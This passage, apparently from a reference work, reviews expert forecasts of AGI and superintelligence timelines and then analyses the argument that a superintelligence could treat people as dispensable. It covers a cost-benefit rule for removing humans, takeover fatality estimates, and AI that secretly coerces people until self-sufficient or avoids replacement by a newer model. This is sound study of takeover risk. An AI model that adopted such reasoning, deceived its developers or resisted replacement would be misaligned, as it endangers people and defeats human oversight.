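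To combine answers, Grace and colleagues first turned each respondent's three answers into a curve from a family called gamma distributions:

F(t) = 1/(Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

F(t) is the chance that machines reach the milestone within t years. k and θ set the shape and scale of the curve, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total chance equal 1. For any k and θ, F(t) approaches 100% as t grows, so no curve in the family can represent someone who thinks the milestone might never arrive.

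Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 19% within 20 and 41% within 50, and believes that if machines haven't succeeded by then, they never will. A gamma curve with k = 1 and θ of about 95 years fits these three answers almost perfectly. But the curve keeps rising after year 50, reaching 50% after 66 years and 90% after about 219. The analysis therefore treats this person as nearly certain that machines will eventually succeed, although they put the chance at only 41%.

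The combined forecast is the average of all the individual curves in each year, so it also rises to certainty. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, says the fitting and the averaging are the two steps that need judgement. These choices matter less for 2047, which is within the range that respondents considered. Respondents who estimated chances usually did so for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so any figure for them beyond about 2073 comes from the shape of the curve. The 2116 date for full automation is far outside that range and could hide a sizeable number of people who would have answered "never".

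### Who took part

Only 15% of the researchers Grace's team contacted took the 2023 survey. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently from those who did.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method. The team wrote to about 20,000 people, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and paid respondents. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. A comparison of 199 surveys suggests that a response rate of around 10% is normal for a mailing of that size. The objection is also mainly about risk. For arrival dates, the known bias probably made the forecast slightly later than a representative sample would have given, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average to respond,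 and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did.

Another selection effect is harder to dismiss. Everyone in these surveys works on AI, which makes them experts on the technology but not on forecasting. Respondents also seem to have underestimated how much they disagree. Their dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) varied widely, yet only 10% thought their views on this differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher's.

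### The panels of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 an AAAI presidential panel published a report on the future of AI research, for which it had polled 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result concerns only one route to AGI, so it doesn't show that most experts doubt AGI itself, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. A researcher who expected a new method to succeed within five years could have given the same answer.

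The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round of questions held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then the year they would expect this if it did happen.

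AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. This is a high bar for office work, but it leaves out physical work.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. It would be a mistake to read this as even odds of AGI by 2050, because the date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100. A rough correction multiplies the two figures:

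| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

If the overall chance rises in a straight line between the last two rows, it passes 50% in about 2057. The remaining 20% covers AGI that never comes, AGI that arrives later (in 2110, for example), and AGI that exists but that most panellists refuse to recognise. For the median expert, the chance of "never" is therefore at most 20% and could be much lower.

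Answers to questions about what a panel will agree on are easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, stated that the average expert saw a 28% chance of slow progress by 2030 and a 23% chance of "rapid" progress, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer on its own. A commenter who had looked at the full report thought it quite possible that the institute had significantly misreported these answers, because the figures may instead be forecasts of the share of panellists who would pick each scenario as the best description of 2030. An expert who expects 23% of the panel to pick "rapid" may be almost sure that progress will be moderate. The 2026 AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

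*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on the growth of computing power give earlier dates, with central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. Part of the difference comes from how AGI is defined, since a forecast for AI that only has to do well on tests will give an earlier date than one for AI that has to replace whole professions.

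### How soon superintelligence would follow

Both main surveys asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist and then estimate the chance of something much better soon afterwards. Müller and Bostrom described this more capable system as machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Grace and colleagues asked about machines vastly better than people in all professions.

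| Respondents | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom: AGI conferences | 15% | 90% |
| Müller and Bostrom: philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% |
| Müller and Bostrom: Greek AI association | 5% | 55% |
| Müller and Bostrom: 100 most cited authors | 5% | 50% |
| Müller and Bostrom: everyone | 10% | 75% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 10% | 60% |

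The 75% figure is again high largely because of the respondents from the AGI conferences. Without them, Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave answers much like those in the 2023 survey. The similarity is a little suspicious, because the two surveys define the starting point differently. HLMI in the 2023 sense already beats human workers at every task, so it is much closer to superintelligence than a machine that merely matches a typical worker. If respondents had taken the definitions literally, the 2023 figures should have been clearly higher.

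Grace and colleagues also asked respondents about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI that does nearly all research makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct. The 30-year figure for vastly better machines rose only from 50% to 60% over the same period. These steady answers could reflect a settled view, or many people may pick a number near the middle when they have no way of working one out. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study of researchers at leading AI companies and academics who have published on self-improving AI, found that they too remain divided.

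These figures are conditional on HLMI, so a forecast of superintelligence must also include the chance of HLMI itself. A 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 60% chance of vastly better machines within 30 years of HLMI imply at least a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2077. The full figure would be higher, because HLMI could also arrive after 2047 and still lead to superintelligence by 2077. This estimate is rough, because the two numbers come from different groups of respondents and one is a median while the other is an average.

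### Mathematics as a test

Most forecasts about AGI cannot be checked yet, but some narrower ones can. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked when 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do them within a year if it chose to. Respondents expected AI to produce theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in 22 years, and to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, or about 2050. More than 1,000 researchers answered the same team's 2024 survey. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives their median date for solving such a problem as about 2054, later than the 2023 forecast.

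AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, with the fluid-flow proof. By October, Todd writes, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. That month OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, also with AI's help. AI took about three years to do what researchers had expected to take 27, and less than two to do what they had expected, at the end of 2024, to take some 30.

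A single early success does not refute a forecast, because a median date of 2050 leaves some chance for 2026. But other groups made the same mistake. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd, who is more bullish than most forecasters, had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, which he did in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

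Respondents also misjudged which jobs would take longest to automate. When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, the most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, ahead of science, healthcare and management. AI has since advanced fastest in computing and mathematics. The respondents may have misjudged this because AI researchers know the difficult parts of their own work better than the difficult parts of nursing.

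### Who has forecast well

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd says, what these leaders expected within six months tended to happen in six to eighteen.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
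|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
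| Share of work tasks that people do with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he has some stake in this conclusion, though he also reports his own mistaken forecasts. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees they were right. The worst forecasting errors were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer and a model can practise millions of times.

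*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, a September 2026 scorecard from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, lists five bold predictions that had been settled. Only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five forecasts are too few to give a meaningful success rate, and the site picks the most attention-getting ones.

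The two records can be reconciled, because forecasters have been too cautious about what AI can do on well-defined tests, while prominent people have been too hasty about when it would take over jobs. HLMI and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI both require good performance across whole occupations, so the failed mathematics forecasts are a reason to move the survey dates earlier, but by far less than 24 years. Some public statements can't be scored because they include no date or test. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (an essay from October 2026) quotes two such remarks, Musk's from February 2025 that "We are on the event horizon of the singularity" and Altman's, four months later, that "We are past the event horizon".

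### Who has changed their mind

Most experts' views had changed only a little by the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel twice, about nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. Both rounds came before the mathematical proofs and before METR's autumn report that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

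That report led to much larger changes. In November, the news site Defense One reported in a headline that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year (Croxton, 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*). Nine days earlier, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead, Daniel Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, had published new estimates with two colleagues in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would satisfy several definitions of superintelligence.

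These forecasts have changed quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI had improved at long programming tasks. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later the whole group favoured 2027.

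The main reason was METR's estimate, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They tried several simpler methods, such as extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI can do, and most gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But they could not work out with any confidence why their model had been wrong, and much of METR's evidence is confidential. Because the estimate was so far from what the model predicted, the estimate may be wrong as well as the model. The new dates deserve attention because the group forecasts publicly and often, but the dates are far less certain than their precision suggests.

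Some researchers inside the industry describe the same experience without giving dates. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) and commented that the speed of progress kept surprising her, "no matter how often I update my predictions". Another signatory, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that leading laboratories were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. People who signed a statement about the dangers of rapid progress are not a random sample of the industry, and many of them gain financially if investors believe progress is rapid.

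Not all experts have changed their minds. Sayash Kapoor still had doubts in November 2026. Marcus was wrong to dismiss the forecast about mathematics, but that forecast concerned problems with checkable proofs, and his error doesn't refute the case against early superintelligence. The largest group of doubters about early arrival is the lesser-known panellists. In May 2026, the median expert among them still gave AGI only about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

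## The argument that people could become dispensable, step by step

Forecasts of when superintelligence might arrive leave open what it would do about people. The dispensability argument starts from the assumption that such a system exists. It has five premises:

1. A superintelligence exists and pursues goals.
2. It does not need human work.
3. It does not value people for their own sake.
4. People use resources it could use, or might interfere with it.
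5. It is able to remove or displace them.

The conclusion is that the system would have reason to remove or displace people. Displacing them could mean taking over their land and power supply, or ending their control over their own affairs.

The argument does not assume that a superintelligence would hate people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt to work on superintelligence, makes this point in *The Problem* with the chess program Stockfish, which captures its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, not because it hates them. The philosopher Vincent Müller writes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a superintelligence might decide to end human existence because its preferences conflict with it, or might end it because it does not really care. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane call the second attitude "cognitive indifference".

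The assumption that a machine would be indifferent to people is easier to defend than the assumption that it would be hostile, because hostility would be a very specific goal. But indifference supports a weaker conclusion, because an indifferent system, unlike a hostile one, would leave people alone if they didn't hinder it or use resources it wanted.

### Three meanings of "dispensable"

"Dispensable" can mean not needed, not valued or in the way, and an argument can easily shift from one meaning to another. Good, for example, moves directly from not being needed to dying out in his phrase about people who "became redundant and ultimately extinct".

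None of the three conditions is enough alone. A family does not need its elderly cat but keeps it out of affection. The owners of a haulage company may feel no affection for their lorries, but they maintain them because they need them. A toddler gets in the way of cooking, but parents do not get rid of the child for that reason.

Two conditions together may not be enough either. Nobody needs or cares about most of the gravel on the seabed, but it stays there because it is in nobody's way. Even something that meets all three conditions can survive. A householder may leave a useless, unloved and annoying wasps' nest at the top of a tall chimney because removing it isn't worth the climb.

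### A rule for weighing the premises

The premises can be combined into a simple rule. It is this reference's own simplification, and none of the writers discussed here states the argument this way. Let w be the worth of human work to the system, v the value it places on people, k the cost and risk of acting against them, and c what their presence costs it. The system has reason to remove people only if

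c > w + v + k

All four quantities must be in the same unit, such as the yearly output of one large data centre. The cost c is the resources people use plus the damage they might do. The expected damage is the chance of serious interference multiplied by the harm it would cause.

Suppose people use resources worth 2 units, and there is a 1% chance that they will do 500 units of damage, perhaps by building a rival system. Then c is 2 + 0.01 × 500, or 7. The table starts with a system that still depends heavily on human work.

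| Situation | w | v | k | w + v + k | c | Reason to remove people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system needs human work | 50 | 2 | 10 | 62 | 7 | No |
| Machines take over the work | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 7 | No |
| The system also grows stronger, so acting is cheap | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | Yes |
| It is so strong that people hardly threaten it | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | No |

When machines take over the work, people lose by far their largest protection, but they are still safe because the system would lose more than it gained by removing them. They stop being safe when the system grows strong enough to remove them with little loss to itself. But a stronger system may also face less danger from people. In the last row, the chance of serious interference has fallen to 0.1%, which cuts the expected damage from 5 units to 0.5, and the system again has no reason to act.

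The numbers are invented, and different ones would give different answers. But the rule does show that premises 2 and 3 are stricter than they need to be. The system could need people a little and value them a little and still have reason to remove them, if the drawbacks of their presence were large enough. The rule treats the system as a single decision-maker that adds up benefits and drawbacks, so it would not fit a system that simply refused to kill anyone.

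### Russell, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI

Stuart Russell's version of the argument is about power, which he defines as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. In *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), he writes that people have power over other species because of their intelligence, and that people intend to build systems with superhuman intelligence. He concludes that people will have to keep power forever over systems more powerful than themselves.

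Russell's puzzle mainly concerns premises 1 and 5. He argues from there that people will give machines their goals and will almost certainly specify them badly, which could lead to catastrophe even if machines never develop goals of their own. For example, a machine told to cure a disease as fast as possible might give no weight to anything its designers forgot to mention.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom gives further support for premise 4. He argues that nearly every final goal would give a superintelligence a reason to acquire resources. People are made of usable matter and depend on much more of it. A system that was more powerful than people and had no regard for them could therefore wipe them out while pursuing an unrelated goal.

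Yudkowsky summarized the idea in a sentence that MIRI quotes as a slogan: the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ...". Taken literally, this is a weak reason, because all living people together weigh roughly 500 billion kilograms, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass.

The remark is more persuasive if it also covers what people need to stay alive, and MIRI's list includes air, sunlight, water and food. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares imagines a system that encloses the Sun to capture its energy. Everyone on Earth would freeze, even if the system never touched them. Soares also considers whether the system might mine asteroids and leave Earth alone. He replies that it could exploit both, as long as it got more energy from the living world than collecting it required.

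MIRI also argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, so they would remain a threat to the first. It adds that machines that copied themselves could multiply so fast that their waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

The rule applies differently if people would die as a by-product of construction. Killing them would take no extra effort, so k would be close to zero. Sparing them would take effort, and c would be whatever the machines lost by building more slowly or somewhere else.

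### Gorillas, ants and horses

Much of the argument's appeal comes from comparisons with animals. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) treats such comparisons as reference classes, sets of similar cases that a forecaster can use as a starting point. He concedes that superhuman AGI is in a real sense unprecedented. The animal cases therefore can't supply a probability, but they can help show which of the four quantities matter.

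Russell calls his puzzle the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago the ancestors of today's gorillas were the dominant primates, and now the survival of gorillas depends on what people decide. According to Information Matters, mountain gorillas almost died out in the 1980s, and conservation has brought their number back to around 1,000. This is good evidence that a species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one without anybody planning it. It is weaker evidence for extinction, because gorillas have survived even though people never needed their work, largely because some people value them.

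The gorilla comparison is flawed because, as a commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) points out, the gorillas' ancestors gave rise to humans by pure chance, whereas people are developing AI themselves. People can try to choose what an AI system will care about, test it first or decide not to build it, none of which gorillas could do with humans. How much this difference helps depends on how well developers can shape a system's goals.

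Rendall and colleagues also compare people trying to control a determined superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult. The children would certainly fail. But most adults look after children, so the comparison supports the claim that people would lose control and gives little evidence about what would happen next.

Rendall and colleagues also quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that somebody in charge of a hydroelectric project will flood an anthill without any malice towards ants. MIRI compares people with the crabgrass on a construction site. Both examples illustrate indifference well, but an engineer may not notice the anthill. A superintelligence flooding a valley would know exactly who lived there, and those people could object, bargain or fight back.

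Dams have not made ants extinct. A dam floods one valley and leaves the others dry, and no engineer has a reason to hunt down the remaining ants. The comparison supports a prediction of human extinction only if the machines' project covers the whole planet, so the argument depends heavily on MIRI's claim about rapidly multiplying machines.

Horses illustrate what can happen when labor loses its economic value. Their numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car, and MIRI notes that people turned surplus horses into glue. Soares acknowledges that the remaining horses are there because some people enjoy having them. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* likewise observes that people now keep far fewer horses, largely for entertainment.

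But horses were property, and their owners decided whether they bred. Horses could not own the cars, learn another trade or vote, whereas people begin with legal rights and own the machines. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* adds that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so they could specialise and trade with it. Motor vehicles could also do nearly everything most owners had kept horses for. The horse comparison cannot show whether AI could replace human work as completely, which is the question premise 2 raises.

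### Extinction and survival without control

A superintelligence could take control of the world and still leave people alive. Humanity's permanent loss of control can be an existential risk, as extinction is, but the two outcomes are very different for the people alive at the time.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes people who live within whatever resources a superintelligence allots them. It argues that their choices could still be their own, just as people obey the laws of physics in every detail without being coerced by them. The comparison is too comforting, because a superintelligence could later reduce the allotment, whereas the laws of physics stay the same.

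The system may also do better by controlling people than by killing them. In the third row of the table, 5 of the 7 units in favor of removing people come from the risk that they will interfere. If the system could end that risk by using 1 unit to guard them, the total in favor of removal would fall to 3 units, including the guarding. That is no more than the 3 units against removal, so people would survive under guard.

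Replying to Soares, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing people. He guessed that killing them would give it only a billionth to a trillionth more resources. Keeping the Earth habitable would mainly delay its expansion, probably by closer to a month than a year. Even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could then be enough. Christiano puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment or helping strangers. Soares answered that his post concerned only an utterly indifferent system, and that a full case for extinction also had to show that AI would not care about people at all.

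But a tiny fraction of a vast total can still be a large amount. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagines a system that counts each person it kills as a loss of 1, a star it uses itself as worth 1,000, and a star that people use as worth 10. With 8 billion people alive, it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing everyone, but it would not give people a single star to use as they liked. It would kill everyone if sparing them meant giving up a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which might well be only a billionth of everything within its reach. Christiano's argument therefore works best for a system that values each additional galaxy less the more it already has.

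The notes, from a group that researches AI safety, distinguish takeover from extinction. They include a guess that if AI systems seized power against their developers' intentions, human extinction would be about 25% likely, and on average about half of all living people would die. Some of those deaths would come from the struggle for power, before any system was secure enough to spare people with little loss to itself.

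Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A system that already controls everything loses almost nothing by waiting a few days, but a system at war with a rival could lose a large share of what it could win. Such competition raises c even if the system's regard for people stays the same.

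## Whether machines could do without human work

If everyone on Earth died tomorrow, every AI system would stop soon afterwards. The dispensability argument's second premise, that a superintelligence would not need human work, is therefore a claim about the future. It depends on whether machines take over a great deal of physical work, and whether they would still gain from dealing with people after that.

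### The people behind a data centre

AI models run on chips in data centres, and both depend on human work. Crews operate the power stations and repair the grid. Miners dig out quartz pure enough for chipmaking, factories turn it into silicon wafers, and chip factories etch circuits into the wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that for years only the Dutch firm ASML has been able to supply. Builders put up the data centres, lorry drivers and ships' crews deliver the parts, and technicians replace whatever breaks.

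The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated how long AI will depend on human work in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agreed, but nobody has mapped the whole chain of work and counted who does what. Cotra would like somebody to do this and track how the number changes.

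Much of the work is hard to automate because it is spread across many places. Somebody has to climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawl under floors to connect them. Lee points out that even if a robot does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, a person still has to be at that mine for the remaining 1%.

A lot of the necessary knowledge is also unwritten. Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from malfunctioning. Cotra answers that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, since chipmakers are already struggling to keep up with demand. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently capable system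 could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

### From barely coping to doing better alone

Machines would be self-sufficient if they could maintain, power and reproduce themselves without human work. Cotra proposed a test for this in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. AI systems would pass if they could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At first they might only have to make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually they would need new mines, chip factories and power stations. They would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from their own factories, and protect the grid from solar storms.

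Before machines could do without people, they would need to have taken over essential work, not just be capable of it. An AI might be able to run a power station by remote control, but if people still did that work by hand when they died, it might not be able to build the necessary robots before the power failed. Cotra expects the delay between the two to be short, because companies in the AI supply chain will race to automate as soon as they can.

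A later post on Planned Obsolescence divides the process into three stages. Cotra notes that in every major sector of the economy, removing the people has always stopped all output, because machines such as tractors have needed people to run them. Machines reach "adequacy" in a sector when they can produce something without people, however little. They reach "parity" when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner adds nothing to a good program.

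The difference between adequacy and supremacy is important to the dispensability argument. Suppose people and machines together produce 100 units, and the machines alone could produce 5. The machines would survive the loss of humanity, but output would fall by 95%, so the worth of human work (w in the rule c > w + v + k) would still be very large. It reaches zero only at supremacy. An AI population could therefore be self-sufficient for years while people remained extremely useful to it.

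Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use because the AI controlling them isn't good enough yet, and AI is improving fast. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind human ones. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. As a reporter, he is also sceptical of predicted timelines. Six years before the interview, he visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunch at a university, and wrote that such robots seemed about to appear everywhere. They still haven't,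 although the ones he saw worked well.

Cotra and Lee also considered a halfway stage, in which people wearing cameras and earpieces do whatever physical tasks an AI dictates. Lee thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people could be enough, alongside millions of robots, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people. The number matters because an AI could bribe or coerce a few thousand people far more easily than tens of millions.

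### Counting robots

Factories had five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that companies installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. That is growth of about 7% a year, a rate at which annual installations would double in ten years. Most of these robots stay in one place and repeat a narrow set of movements. The federation also counted almost 250,000 new professional service robots in 2025, up 24%, with the largest group in transport and logistics (IFR, 2026). Factories have only 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees.

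Humanoid robots are much rarer, but their numbers are growing much faster. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports differing counts for the first half of 2026. One research firm counted 19,100 shipments worldwide and another, Counterpoint Research, counted more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that China shipped more than 19,000, which implies a world total of about 24,000. Counterpoint estimated that shipments grew nearly 300% in a year and expected more than 50,000 in all of 2026. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reports that demand has come mainly from entertainment, education, research and the collection of training data. Counterpoint expects services and industry to become the main source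 of demand in the next five years.

If production started at 50,000 in 2026 and doubled every year, companies would have built about 100 million humanoids by the end of 2036. That is the low end of the 100 million to one billion that Lee thinks could replace human workers, and the timing is close to Cotra's ten years. But the total includes robots that have worn out. If each one lasted a year, about 51 million would be in use at the end of 2036, and if each lasted a week, only about a million. Lee therefore watches the cost of repairs as closely as the number of robots. The projection also assumes that customers want the robots, and those that sell well for entertainment may not be able to repair an electrical transformer.

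### How fast a robot economy could grow

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, supposed that AI could do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost and calculated how fast industry could then expand. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An entry for aluminium, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining used to make it. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

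An economy that needs no workers can use its output to build more mines, factories and robots, which can then build still more. The mathematician John von Neumann devised a method for finding the fastest rate at which such a system can grow. Binder applied this method to the tables and found that a fully automated economy using American methods could double its physical output in about a year, or in well under two years counting construction time. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of the total. Today's economy grows far more slowly, largely because there is little point in building factories without workers to staff them.

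These rates apply once the automated economy exists. Binder estimates that, starting from today's factories, total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. The incentive to build robots would be strong, because a $30,000 robot that replaced a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working day and night.

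Binder disagrees with Lee about hands. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, two rigid fingers on a cable, and people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. He thinks such machines lacked only a cheap and competent controller, and that engineers would redesign the work to suit the robots, much as a programming agent works without typing on a keyboard. These examples make it plausible that crude hardware could do most industrial work. They are weaker evidence about durability, because a person was always available to repair the hook.

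Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the EA Forum remarked that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right. The growth rate follows from the tables, but the tables can't show whether robots will replace every worker.

Binder considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in twenty. Workers released from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. A few such tasks would therefore be only a minor obstacle to growth, but they could be decisive against the argument that machines might no longer need people. If the remaining task was essential, even an economy twenty times the size of today's would stop without people to do it.

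### Killing the people who run the power stations

An AI that killed everyone before it could maintain itself without people would itself stop running. This is a sound objection to stories in which a superintelligence wipes out humanity as soon as it is built. Cotra accepts the objection, and she chose self-sufficiency as a milestone partly because AI systems would have to reach it before they could kill everyone and survive.

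She replies that a system could wait until it no longer needed people, and could use people to reach that point sooner. It might persuade or force them to build what it needed, perhaps in secret. It might also take control first and rely on human labor for years afterward. Dependence on people therefore limits how soon a system could do without them, but gives it no reason to preserve them after that.

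But waiting is also risky for the system. The company might discover its intentions, or replace it with a newer model that had different goals. The system would also have to judge correctly when it could do without people. Cotra expects a period in which nobody can be sure whether people are still needed, with robots doing most of the work and people doing the rest. Overlooking one essential job could be fatal to the system, so a careful one would leave a wide margin of safety.

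Machines that needed some people would not necessarily need everyone. Tens of millions of workers are less than 1% of the world's population. Those workers rely on farmers, doctors and teachers, which protects many more people, but not obviously all eight billion.

### Trade between unequal partners

People might still be safe if machines could do everything better, because the machines could gain by trading with them. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both benefit from trade even if one is better at making everything. This is due to comparative advantage, the ability to produce something while giving up less of other goods than a trading partner would.

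Suppose an AI can make either 100 units of good A or 50 units of good B in an hour, and a person can make 1 unit of either. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up 2 A for each B it makes, while the person gives up only 1 A. If they trade at 1.5 A per B, the person can spend an hour making 1 B and exchange it for 1.5 A, which is half a unit more than they could have made in that hour. The AI gives 1.5 A for a B that it would have given up 2 A to make, so it also gains half a unit of A. Any rate between 1 and 2 A per B benefits both.

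The arithmetic is correct, but it only compares trading with being left alone. The AI could also take what the person lives on. Suppose the land and energy that support an hour of human work could produce 3 A if the AI used them.

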